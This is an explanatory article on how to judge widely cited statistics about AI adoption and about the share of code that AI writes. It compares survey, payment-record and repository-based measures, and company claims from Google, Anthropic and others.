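# How reliable are the widely cited statistics on how much work AI already does?

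## What a statistic about AI's work measures, and how to check one

Statistics on how much work artificial intelligence (AI) already does come from companies' statements about themselves, surveys of firms and workers, records of payments and use, models of which jobs AI could affect, and counts of layoffs. News stories, hearings and forecasts repeat the results, often without the details needed to compare them. The figures for business use of AI look especially hard to reconcile. About a quarter of US firms with employees were using AI in the autumn of 2026, according to the US Census Bureau's fortnightly readings, tabulated in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Ramp, which supplies corporate cards and bill payment, found that 55.9% of US businesses on its platform paid for AI in September. Nearly nine in ten respondents to the consulting firm McKinsey's 2026 survey said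 their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one business function.

All three figures can be accurate because they measure different things. The Census Bureau asks a representative sample of employers about their AI use in the previous two weeks. Ramp checks whether its own customers paid for AI within a month. McKinsey surveys people in 97 countries, more than a third of them at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Benaich (2026) compares the three in *AI adoption in 2026* and concludes that no single AI adoption rate exists. An adoption rate is the share of firms or people that count as using AI under a stated definition of use and over a stated period. Changing the definition or the period can change the rate even when nothing in the economy has changed.

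### From tasks AI could do to jobs lost

Much of the confusion arises because "work AI does" can refer to any of several stages, each of which can happen without the next. A job contains tasks that AI could do. The employer gives staff access to a tool, some of them try it, and some of those come to use it regularly. The tool then contributes to what they produce, the work takes less time, each worker produces more, and the employer may end up needing fewer people.

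Economists call a job exposed to AI if they judge that AI could do or speed up some of its tasks. An exposure estimate doesn't measure whether anyone has bought the tool or whether the job will disappear. Measures of access are a little more informative, but they still overstate use. About 54% of the US labour force in November 2025 worked at firms that used large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note that compares three surveys. About 41% of workers said they used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) for work. Part of the gap arises because the 54% includes everyone at a firm that has adopted AI, even those who never use it.

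"Use" can also mean anything from occasional to daily use. In the household survey behind the 41%, about 35% had used generative AI at work at least once in the previous week, and 12% had used it daily. Counting hours instead of users gives an even smaller figure. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds of the executives regularly used AI, for an average of 1.5 hours a week, which is under 4% of a 40-hour week.

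How far a count of users can stray from a count of output is clearest where researchers have measured both for the same people. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, studied workers on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research studies. They linked the ChatGPT histories that 408 weekly users had donated to the records of those users' 712,930 submissions (a submission is one worker's response to one study), which were spread over more than 127,000 studies. Of the workers, 68% had used ChatGPT on at least one study. Of the submissions, 1% involved it, and 21 workers accounted for nearly two thirds of those. Someone who quoted the 68% as the share of this work that AI does would be wrong by a factor of almost seventy. (The 1% may itself be somewhat off, since most of the donors also used other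 AI services whose records the researchers did not collect.)

AI's share of the output also doesn't determine how much time it saves. A worker may spend the saved minutes checking and correcting the draft, or may finish early and do no extra work, which leaves output per worker unchanged. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of the executives they surveyed worked at firms that actively use AI, yet nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the past three years. Those answers predate the models of 2026, so they are a poor guide to the present, but they show how wide the gap between use and effect can be.

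More output per worker need not reduce employment either, because a firm that can produce more cheaply may sell more. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports results from a Census Bureau supplement covering November 2025 to February 2026. In 2.3% of answers, businesses reported that AI had raised their employment, in 2.0% that it had cut it, and in 95.7% that it had made no difference. How a firm uses AI seems to matter. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed the same supplement and found that employment declines were associated with building AI into business functions and investing in operations. Once they held those factors constant, they found no such link for workers' use of AI for their own tasks.

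Citing exposure as though it were job loss overstates what AI does. It is also a mistake to cite the 95.7% as proof that AI does hardly any work, because AI can write a good part of a firm's documents or code while headcount stays the same.

### Numerators, denominators and weights

A percentage divides the number of things that meet a definition (the numerator) by the number of things the researcher looked at (the denominator). The unit is the kind of thing counted, such as a firm, a worker, a task, an hour or a line of code. The period is the window of time covered, and the respondent is the person who answers, often on behalf of many others. In Ramp's index, the numerator is the number of firms that made any payment for an AI product in the month, the denominator is its sample of more than 85,000 US businesses, and the unit is the firm. There is no respondent, because Ramp works from usage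 records, which are data that a tool or payment system logs automatically (in this case card transactions, receipts and bills). In McKinsey's survey, the unit is a person describing their organisation, but headlines readily turn nine in ten people into nine in ten organisations.

Weighting determines how much each unit counts, and a change in weighting can move a figure more than a real change in behaviour does. For example, if an economy has 500 workers spread unevenly across ten firms, the share of firms that use AI can be very different from the share of workers employed by those firms.

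| Firms | Staff at each | Does the firm use AI? | Staff who use it themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large firm | 300 | Yes | 140 |
| One medium firm | 120 | No | 0 |
| One small firm | 10 | Yes | 10 |
| Seven small firms | 10 | No | 0 |

Three ways of measuring AI use at the same ten firms on the same day give different rates. Two of the firms use AI, so the firm-weighted rate, which counts every firm once, is 20%. Those two firms employ 310 of the 500 workers, so the employment-weighted rate, which counts each firm in proportion to its staff, is 62%. Across all ten firms, 150 workers use AI, which is 30% of the workforce.

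The two weighted rates also change by different amounts when firms start or stop using AI. If the seven small firms that don't use AI all adopted it, the firm-weighted rate would rise from 20% to 90%, but the employment-weighted rate would rise only from 62% to 76%. If instead the large firm stopped using AI, the firm-weighted rate would fall from 20% to 10% and the employment-weighted rate from 62% to 2%.

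The real US economy is similarly lopsided. According to Allen, firms with fewer than 50 staff make up 95% of all firms and employ about 27% of workers, while the 0.9% of firms with 250 or more staff employ 56%. Large firms also use AI more. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six Census readings up to early October 2026 and got about 41% for firms with at least 250 staff, against 21% to 24% for the size classes below 50. Weighting by employment therefore raises the US rate. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, or 32% when weighted by employment, from the same survey over the same months. The firm-weighted rate measures the share of businesses that have adopted AI, and the employment-weighted rate measures the share of people who work at one that has. Measuring the share of people who use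 AI themselves requires asking or observing people.

### Where the errors come from

Vague wording is the most common problem. Nathan Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a research group, describes one business whose workers need AI to make what it sells, and another that has only automated its customer service. Whether both count as using AI depends on how the question is worded. Respondents also differ over what AI is, so even honest answers can be far from an accurate count. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* cites a Gallup and Telescope study from late 2024 in which about 99% of Americans used a product with AI features every week, such as a navigation app, but only 36% realised that these products use AI.

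Making a sample larger doesn't make it representative. Suppose a card company served four firms in the invented economy: the large one, the medium one, the small AI user and one other small firm. It would correctly find that half its customers use AI, although the firm-weighted rate for the whole economy is 20%. Ramp's sample has 85,000 firms, while Allen counts roughly 20,000 that answered each Census round in late 2025. But the Census Bureau designs its sample to mirror the country's firms, and Ramp's includes only its customers.

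About one in ten respondents in those late-2025 Census rounds ticked "do not know", which is the right answer from someone who cannot see what colleagues do. People who guess are a harder problem. A manager can truthfully report that the firm has no AI while staff use it on personal accounts. Bonney and colleagues found workers using AI at firms that had not adopted it, as well as the reverse.

Other respondents know the answer but don't report it accurately. Social desirability bias is the tendency to misreport attitudes or behaviour to look more acceptable, and *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) calls it a pervasive threat to survey data. For *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) asked 338 university students about their own use of AI and their peers'. The students' estimates were about 30 percentage points higher for their peers than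 for themselves. The researchers suspect shame, though KQED points out that students may also overestimate what their peers do. At work, people may instead exaggerate their use. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the interviewer suggested that staff might over-report to employers who want them to use AI, and Imas agreed that context matters. Allen thinks the bias has probably shifted from hiding AI use, when firms worried about security, to advertising it, now that executives face pressure to show efficiency.

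Researchers can test for the bias with a list experiment. One group sees a few harmless statements and reports only how many are true. Another group sees the same statements plus the sensitive one. Nobody reveals which statements are true, and the difference between the groups' average counts gives the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true. Sehgal and colleagues ran a version of this on Prolific. When asked directly, 11% of workers admitted to having used AI on a study, and the list method gave 14%, a difference small enough to be chance. Embarrassment in front of the researcher does not seem to explain much. Yet 63% of those surveyed used ChatGPT weekly, and if the 68% found in the donated histories held for these weekly users, the true figure would be above 40%. Forgetting may account for some of the shortfall, and so may differences between the two groups. The workers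 who donated histories had made about 1,750 submissions each on average, so they had many chances to have used ChatGPT at least once.

A speaker's financial interest is a reason to check a number, but it does not refute the number. Ramp, which sells software for managing spending on AI, published an article titled *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. Its complaint about the narrow question the Bureau used until November 2025 had merit. When the Bureau asked about any business function instead of only the production of goods and services, the rate rose from 10% to 17%. Ramp also states that its own method probably misses firms that rely on free tools. A financial interest is more likely to affect which definition a company picks and which results it announces than to lead to false arithmetic.

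The last error is a missing counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without AI, which any claim about AI's effect needs for comparison. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents credited AI with some positive impact on operating earnings, but as Benaich notes, this does not estimate what earnings would have been otherwise. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not is little better. Yotzov and colleagues found higher use at more productive firms, which might well be ahead even if their AI did nothing. A missing counterfactual can just as easily hide a benefit, since a firm whose sales stayed flat after adopting AI might have shrunk without it.

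### Six questions to put to a figure

Readers can catch most of these errors by asking six questions. One example to try them on is *Which businesses are using AI technology?*, an October 2026 post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis's FRED Blog. Its summary is that, as of September 2026, more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product or service.

1. Who said it first? Ramp did, and the post credits it. The trail is often longer. Bloomberg Law's *AI Business Boom Includes Performance Woes, Stanford Index Shows* (2026) attributes to Stanford University the finding that 88% of organisations use AI, but Stanford's index collates other bodies' surveys.
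2. In what words? Ramp's were "55.9% of U.S. businesses on Ramp". The last two words dropped out on the way to the summary.
3. What did they count? Firms with at least one payment for AI. A single subscription is enough, and the median paying firm spent $15.70 per employee in the month.
4. Out of what? Ramp's sample of its own customers, which nobody drew to represent American business.
5. Over what period? One calendar month, against two weeks in the Census Bureau's question.
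6. What would have shown it wrong? For Ramp's own statement, an audit of its receipts. For the version about all businesses, a representative survey, and one exists: the Census Bureau's rate includes firms that use only free tools and still comes to about a quarter. Unless a great many firms pay for AI that they do not use, or answer the Bureau wrongly, "more than half of all businesses" is too high by a factor of about two.

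For some figures, the sixth question has no answer. No later count of jobs could confirm or refute a forecast that AI will "affect" some number of jobs if the forecast has no date and no definition of "affect".

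## Company statements about the share of their own code written by AI

The best-known figure comes from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who wrote in *Cloud Next '26* (April 2026) that AI generates 75% of the company's new code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts its own share at more than 80%. Both figures are AI code shares, meaning the percentage of some body of new code that a company attributes to AI. An AI code share depends on which code the company counts and whether it credits AI or a person for each piece.

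Companies store their code in systems that record who changed what and when, so programming is better documented than most office work. A software firm can therefore measure AI's share of its output more closely than a survey could. But executives who quote this share on earnings calls and podcasts seldom explain what the company counted.

### What companies can count

The longest-established measure comes from code completion, the editor feature that suggests the next few words or lines while an engineer types. Two Google engineers, Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, published the company's formula for it:

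AI code share = accepted characters ÷ (typed characters + accepted characters)

Accepted characters are those in the AI suggestions that engineers accepted. The formula leaves out pasted text. It also doesn't account for later changes, so a suggestion that an engineer accepts and then deletes still counts toward AI's share.

Counting merged code avoids that problem. Merged code is code that a team has accepted into its shared codebase, as opposed to drafts, one-off scripts and discarded output. The company divides the lines it can trace to an AI tool by all the lines it merged:

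AI share of merged code = merged lines traced to AI ÷ all merged lines

The hard part is tracing which code came from AI. If an engineer pastes in forty lines from a chatbot, the log may well show them as the engineer's own. Companies also have to decide how to count a line that AI drafted and a person half rewrote.

Companies can trace whole batches of code more easily than individual lines. Programmers save their changes in batches called commits and submit them to colleagues for review in pull requests before merging them. Some AI tools add a signature to the commits or pull requests they work on, so a company can report the share that has one. But this measure counts a batch with five AI-written lines and five hundred human-written ones the same as a batch written entirely by AI.

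Finally, a company can ask its staff what share of their code AI wrote, or an executive can estimate it. An estimate can include work that no log records, such as a script that someone runs once and deletes, but outsiders cannot check how it was made.

The choice among these measures matters more as AI writes more of the code. Suppose an engineer types 200 lines in a day and accepts another 300 suggested by AI. A coding agent, an AI system that carries out a programming task over many steps with little human typing, writes 1,500 more, of which the engineer keeps 500. If all lines are equally long and the team merges everything the engineer keeps, three definitions of the AI-written share give three different results.

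| What the company counts | AI's lines | All lines | AI code share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed lines and accepted suggestions | 300 | 500 | 60% |
| Merged lines | 800 | 1,000 | 80% |
| Every line anyone or anything produced | 1,800 | 2,000 | 90% |

The engineer typed the same 200 lines in every row. The completion formula leaves out the agent's lines because they were neither typed nor accepted as suggestions in the editor. Counting everything credits AI with 1,000 unwanted lines. Other choices widen the range further. If the company could trace the agent's lines but not the accepted suggestions, AI's share of merged code would be 50%. If the engineer saved the day's work as a single commit and the agent signed it, AI would have contributed to 100% of the day's commits.

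### Google's quarter, half and three quarters

Google first gave a figure in October 2024, when Pichai (2024) told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. He updated it in the *2025 Q1 Earnings Call* (2025) of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Anat Ashkenazi, the finance chief, gave a third figure in Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) and a fourth in February 2026, which Computer Weekly reported, and the wording changed each time.

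| When | Who | Figure | Operative words |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Pichai | more than a quarter | "generated by AI, then reviewed and accepted by engineers" |
| April 2025 | Pichai | well over 30% | "involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions" |
| October 2025 | Ashkenazi | nearly half | "all code generated by AI" |
| February 2026 | Ashkenazi | about 50% | "written by coding agents" |
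| April 2026 | Pichai | 75% | "AI-generated and approved by engineers" |

Pichai's April 2025 wording is the loosest. He referred to checked-in code, meaning code that engineers have added to the shared codebase, and gave 25% as the earlier value of the same figure. Taken literally, his wording would include any change in which the author had accepted even one AI suggestion, so the figure would be a share of changes rather than of lines.

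Ashkenazi's February 2026 wording is the strongest. If agents alone had written half the code, suggestions and other AI tools should have raised the total well above the "nearly half" of the previous October. She more likely meant AI tools in general, since Pichai said in April that the company was "now shifting to" agents.

None of the five statements comes with a formula, and the one Google had already published doesn't fit them. Chandra and Tabachnyk's measure stood at 50% in June 2024, four months before Pichai told investors "more than a quarter". Google engineers have since published a second version. Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*, include pasted text in the denominator, apart from whole files and pastes of 1,000 characters or more:

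AI code share = accepted characters ÷ (typed + pasted + accepted characters)

Over four weeks in March 2025, the share of characters written by AI was 28.7% with pasted text included in the total and 70.6% without it. These figures imply that, of every 100 characters in the total that includes pasted text, engineers pasted about 59, accepted 29 from AI and typed 12.

One reason to leave out pasted text is that much of it is presumably existing code being moved from one file to another. But an engineer who pastes in a function still adds it to the program. Some pasted text may also come from a chatbot, in which case the second formula treats AI-written code as not written by AI.

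The 28.7% is close to the "well over 30%" that Pichai gave a few weeks later, while the 70.6% is more than double that. The early investor figures may rest on something like the second formula, perhaps with other AI tools added, but Google has published nothing that confirms or rules this out. Completion alone is very unlikely to account for the 75% of April 2026. By then Pichai was writing about engineers who launch teams of agents, and neither formula counts lines written by agents. The condition that engineers approved the code suggests that the figure counts code that passed review, which would be closer to merged code than to everything AI produced.

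Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) presents Google's figures of 25%, 50% and 75% as one trend. The rise from 50% to 75% is fairly reliable, because Pichai compared the 75% with 50% "last fall" and so presumably used the same method for both. The rise from 25% to 75% is less certain, because the method may have changed along the way to include agents.

The 75% figure is also probably too low for December 2026. Google's share had risen by 25 percentage points in roughly the six months before Pichai announced that figure. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) still gave it as current on 21 October 2026, six months after the announcement.

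News reports have introduced further errors. According to ITPro's *Google CEO says more than 25% of the company's code is now AI-generated*, AI had generated over a quarter of Google's internal source code, but Pichai had referred only to new code. The difference is large for a company with a lot of old code. If a codebase of 100 million lines grows by 10 million in a year and AI writes a quarter of the additions, that code makes up about 2% of the total. CRN's *Google Q1 2025 Earnings* (2025) misreported Pichai's 30%, a share of code, as the share of employees who accept AI-suggested code.

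### Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies

In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put the company's share between 20% and 30%. According to the technology news site TechSpot, he was referring to code inside the company's repositories (its stores of shared code) and in some projects, and described that code as "written by software". Code inside the repositories could mean all the code Microsoft holds or only recent additions, and "software" could include the ordinary programs that generated routine code long before language models existed. In Fortune, Nolan (2026) reports in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that AI generates about 30% of Microsoft's code, omitting the lower end of the range and the qualification about projects.

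In May 2026, TechSpot was still quoting Nadella's range alongside Google's 75%. Google's figure had been "well over 30%" in the month Nadella spoke, so much of the apparent gap between the two companies may be due to the year between the two statements.

For OpenAI, the 100% in Nolan's headline comes from one researcher, who posts on X under the pseudonym Roon. Asked what share of their coding AI does, Roon answered, "100%, I don't write code anymore." That is good evidence about Roon's own work, but it doesn't show the average across OpenAI's many engineers, and the article gives no company-wide figure.

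TechSpot also collected figures from companies that use AI tools but don't build leading models. Airbnb's chief executive gave 60%, and DoorDash's said "well north of half". Snap reported more than 65% of new code, and Robinhood's chief executive estimated about 50%. The property firm Compass gave 30% to 40%. At Chime, a financial technology company, the AI-assisted share of shipped code rose from 29% to 84% in four months, the largest jump.

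The Chime figure is less surprising than it looks because it counts AI-assisted code. Once an engineer keeps an AI tool open all day, nearly everything they ship is AI-assisted, even if they wrote most of the lines themselves. TechSpot warns that some of the companies count new code, others count shipped code, and others count AI-assisted work.

### Anthropic and the 90% prediction

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in an interview that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He added that within twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it. He expected that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions.

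The six months ended in September 2025, when Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In October, Amodei acknowledged to Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that some people thought the prediction had failed, but said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true "on many teams" but not uniformly. Several news stories reported that the prediction was "absolutely true" but left out this qualification.

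The qualification changes the meaning a great deal. If AI wrote 90% of the code on four of a company's ten teams and 25% on the other six, and all ten merged the same amount of code, the company-wide share would be 51%.

That is close to the estimate in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published the same month. It concluded that AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of Anthropic's teams and about 50% across the company. If all useful code is counted, including scripts run only once, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

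Most of the disagreement is about which code to count. Redwood Research counted the kind of code that Anthropic's employees write or might have written, as measured by what reaches the company's repositories. It left out code that models produce during their own training, and probably also one-off code that nobody merges. It included code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, as long as people do write that kind of code. Under that rule, Redwood called the prediction "probably false in a straightforward sense". It expected Anthropic to reach 90% between December 2025 and June 2026, nine to fifteen months after the prediction.

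The rule was generous to Amodei in one respect, because his original remark was about code in general and didn't mention Anthropic. Redwood Research noted that the prediction looks substantially worse as a claim about all professional programming. The 50% is an informed estimate rather than a measurement, since it rests on Amodei's public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic staff, not on the company's logs. Another weakness is that the writer had predicted Amodei would be wrong. Still, the post gives its sources and its definition, which the statements it examines did not. The writer also asks Anthropic to publish a figure and explain precisely how the company measured it.

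Anthropic's statements remained inconsistent in the first half of 2026. In January Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, the company's coding agent, wrote that AI had written 100% of his code for more than two months and that he no longer made even small edits by hand. He had shipped 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before. He put the company-wide share at "pretty much 100%", but an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that it was 70% to 90%, and about 90% for Claude Code itself. In May, Krishna Rao, the finance chief, said "90%-plus" on a podcast.

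In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. A footnote defines this as the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. According to the footnote, Anthropic's leaders quote a higher figure, "90% or more", because their estimate includes scripts and experimental code. Eight months earlier, Redwood Research had found a similar but wider gap between the AI-written share of merged code and that of all useful code.

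Of the 2026 figures, only the 80% has a stated numerator, denominator and date. Rao's "90%-plus" is compatible with the 80% if it covers the broader body of code, for which Anthropic has published no count. The spokesperson's range is twenty percentage points wide, with no definition of what it measures. Cherny's 100% for his own work is specific, and Anthropic's records could confirm it. His company-wide figure is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's range or the later count.

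Amodei's prediction did not come true on time by the narrow measure. Eight months after the six-month window ended, Claude's documented share of merged code was over 80%, though this may be an underestimate. Anthropic says that its tracing has gaps and that the lines it doesn't credit to Claude include auto-generated code that no person wrote. If Claude's share were exactly 80% and half of the remainder were auto-generated, Claude would have written about 89% of the code written by either Claude or a person. Redwood Research's window of nine to fifteen months looks roughly right.

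### How much of the rise is real

Changes of definition can't explain most of Anthropic's increase. Anthropic reports that Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025 and passed 80% about fifteen months later. Part of that increase is probably an artefact of an early figure that was too low. Anthropic's engineers were already copying code from chatbots into their editors, and tracing of this kind is likely to have credited much of that code to the engineers. But the later figure is also too low, for the reasons in Anthropic's footnote, and an underestimate at the start doesn't weaken the conclusion that AI now writes most of the company's code.

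Another of Anthropic's figures allows a rough check on the 80% share. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, the other 20% was still 1.6 times what an engineer merged per day in 2024, when nearly all code counted as human work. This calculation is approximate because it combines a figure for the typical engineer with a company-wide share. Engineers with coding agents probably don't type more code by hand than they did before, especially as some say they have stopped typing code altogether. Much of the remaining 20% is more likely to be auto-generated code or work by Claude that the tracing missed. In that case, the true share is well above 80%.

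Google offers less evidence, but it supports the same conclusion. Whatever its counting method, the share of code it attributes to AI rose from about half to three quarters in about six months. Together with the statements from companies that only buy these tools, this is strong evidence that the rise is real and that AI writes most new code at the leading labs.

The companies have reasons to want high numbers. Google describes itself as "customer zero" for the technology it sells, and Cherny runs the product he credits with writing all his code. Some of the pressure also raises the real share. Semafor notes that Meta was aiming for levels similar to Google's by mid-2026, and such a target gives engineers a reason to use AI whether or not it helps. Redwood Research suspected that Anthropic's staff were using AI as much as possible partly to learn how to get more out of it and partly to test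 their own product. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write.

A high AI code share is also easy to misread as the share of engineers' former work that AI has taken over. If an engineer keeps typing 200 lines a day while an agent adds 800 merged lines, the AI share rises from 0% to 80%, though the engineer has handed over none of the old work. Some of Anthropic's new code is additional work of this kind. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic cites the fixes as an example of work that would not have been done otherwise.

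Lines of code are a poor measure of value, and more code does not necessarily mean more finished software. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The share of code written by AI also leaves out the work of deciding what to build, directing the agents and reviewing their output. Anthropic reports that human review has become a new bottleneck as the volume of code has grown.

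## Estimates of AI-written code across the whole software industry

No company's logs cover the whole software industry, so researchers estimate the industry-wide share of AI-written code by surveying developers, counting activity on GitHub (the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and review code), or training software to recognise AI-written code. These methods have produced figures of 42%, 47%, "more than 40%" and 30%. The figures count different things, and the oldest is nearly two years older than the newest, so they agree less than they appear to.

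### What developers report

The 42% comes from Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, asked developers in October 2025 what percentage of the code they had committed or contributed was "generated or significantly assisted by AI tools". Of the 1,149 respondents, 979 answered this question. They put the share at 6% for 2023 and 19% for 2024, and they expected 55% in 2026 and 65% in 2027. Only the 42% describes the time of the survey. The other points on the steep curve in Sonar's chart are respondents' recollections and forecasts.

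Sonar surveyed only people who had used AI in their job within the past year, which raises the average. If one developer in ten had not used it and wrote everything by hand, the average for all developers would be 38%. The larger problem is that the question sets no threshold for "significantly assisted". If a programmer writes a function, asks a chatbot why it fails and changes two lines, some respondents will count the whole function as assisted and others will count none of it.

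JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) separates the categories that Sonar merged. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, asked more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 about the code they had produced for work in the previous month. On average, they reported that 47% was fully generated by agents, 38% was their own work with some AI assistance, and 27% was written without AI.

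Those shares add up to 112%. Respondents chose from bands such as 1%–20%, and JetBrains replaced each band with its midpoint. A developer whose true shares were 90%, 5% and 5% would therefore enter the average as 90%, 10.5% and 10.5%, which totals 111%. JetBrains removed only the most inconsistent answers, such as those whose lowest possible values added up to more than 150%. Scaling the averages back to 100% gives roughly 42% generated, 34% assisted and 24% manual.

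On that scale, a definition like Sonar's, which includes assisted code, would give about 76%. A definition that counts only what agents wrote would give 42%. If AI contributed half the lines in the assisted code, its share of lines would be 59%. So the 42% from Sonar and the 47% from JetBrains don't confirm each other. The second excludes a category that the first includes, and the small gap between them probably hides a large rise over the intervening months. (The comparison is loose, since "some AI assistance" is a lower bar than "significantly assisted".)

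Both surveys average across developers, not lines of code. This is likely to understate AI's share of the code, because developers who rely on agents probably produce more code than those who don't. For example, if one developer writes 100 lines, 20% of them with AI, and another produces 900 lines, 80% of them with AI, the average of their answers is 50%, but AI wrote 74% of the lines.

Neither average describes a typical programmer. JetBrains found that about 22% of developers generate more than 80% of their code with agents, while C and C++ programmers write 38% of theirs by hand. All these figures also rely on programmers' impressions of the past month, because few keep a tally.

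### What GitHub counts

According to GitHub's annual activity report, *Octoverse* (2026), more than 40% of pull requests on the site in September 2026 started with a coding agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) gives the volume as 110 million, about six times March's. The headline of Constantin's *GitHub Universe* (2026) shortens this to "agents start 40% of PRs", omitting the month even though the share had more than doubled in half a year.

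GitHub counts a corrected spelling mistake and a 10,000-line rewrite as one pull request each. A request counts as agent-started even if a person later replaces most of the agent's work, but not if a person pastes in code from a chatbot and opens the request by hand. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that GitHub describes the figure as a minimum, because it includes only agents that the company can detect. About 87% of agent-started requests change more than one file, compared with 79% of the others. Agents are evidently not reaching 40% mostly through tiny edits, though the number of files is only a rough guide to the number of lines.

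The figure also doesn't show how many of those pull requests anyone accepted. In the twelve months to September, people and programs merged an average of 3.5 million pull requests a day, or about 105 million a month. Agents opened more than that in September alone. These numbers don't give a merge rate, because activity grew so fast that September's merged total must have been well above the average.

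The number of pull requests credited to no agent may have grown by as much as four fifths between March and September, so the rise from 17% to 40% doesn't mean that agents took over requests that people used to write. The rounded figures imply that GitHub received about 108 million pull requests in March, about 90 million of them with no detected agent. In September it received at most 275 million, up to 165 million of them with no detected agent. Some of the requests credited to no agent were probably the work of agents that GitHub failed to detect, and some came from older kinds of automation.

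Bots were opening pull requests in bulk long before language models could program. Dependabot, for example, proposes an update whenever an outside package that a project relies on has a new version. In one 30-day count, Star History's *The State of Coding AI on GitHub* found 403,000 pull requests from Dependabot, 272,000 from a bot called Pull and 120,000 from another called Renovate, compared with about 89,000 from Copilot, GitHub's own AI assistant. The older bots' requests contain little new code, and they lower the agents' share wherever the total includes them.

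Bulk activity by the agents themselves has the opposite effect. One person can set an agent to send changes to hundreds of projects that never asked for them. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examines pull requests that open-source maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI output. Their volume began rising in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Maintainers rarely merged them and typically closed them within three days. GitHub acknowledges in its *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* (2026) that the growth in contributions has strained several communities, and it now lets projects cap the number of open pull requests.

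No one knows how much of the 110 million is of this kind. Vanderose's sample includes only requests that someone had already complained about, sometimes just because they looked like AI, so it can't be used to estimate a rate for the rest. Some evidence points the other way. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) tracked a million open-source repositories, in which the share of pull requests with an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. Over the same period, rejections fell relative to acceptances.

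### Signatures in public code

Outsiders can't inspect GitHub's private repositories, but they can search public ones for the signatures that many agents leave. Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, a tracker of coding agents, found these signatures on 32.5% of the pull requests it had sampled up to 27 September 2026. That is reasonably close to GitHub's figure for the same month, given that GitHub can also see private work and agents that leave no public mark.

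A second sample from the same organisation gave a much lower result. As of 1 December, Amplifying (2026) found a public agent signal on 17.8% of the 1,990 most recent public pull requests. Agents are unlikely to have lost half their share in two months. At September's pace of up to a hundred pull requests a second on GitHub, the latest 1,990 public ones probably cover only minutes, so the result may depend on which bots and time zones were active at the time.

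Counts of declared AI use in widely used packages are lower still. Stephen O'Grady of RedMonk, an analyst firm, searched commits to fifteen large projects in the first half of 2026 for two kinds of explicit declaration and found them in under 1%. Over the same six months, *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) found a rate of 4.13%, counting four kinds of declaration across 5,682 repositories behind the most-depended-on packages. The monthly rate in that count rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026.

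Both counts are minimums, as O'Grady said of the first. Programmers can delete a signature or never add one, and submitters had disclosed AI use in only 14% of the flagged pull requests in Vanderose's sample. Maintainers of critical packages may also be slower than most to allow AI agents. The elevenfold rise within a year is more informative than the 5%, although part of the rise may have come from programmers switching to tools that sign their work by default.

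Counting projects instead of commits gives a higher figure from the same kind of trace. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects were using coding agents in early 2026. A single agent-written change can be enough for a project to count as using agents, just as a single subscription made a firm an AI adopter in Ramp's index.

### Detecting AI code from its style

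A classifier can in principle find AI-written code that carries no signature. The best-known attempt is by Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, who estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of the Python functions that US contributors added to open-source projects on GitHub by December 2024. (A function is a named block of code that performs one task.)

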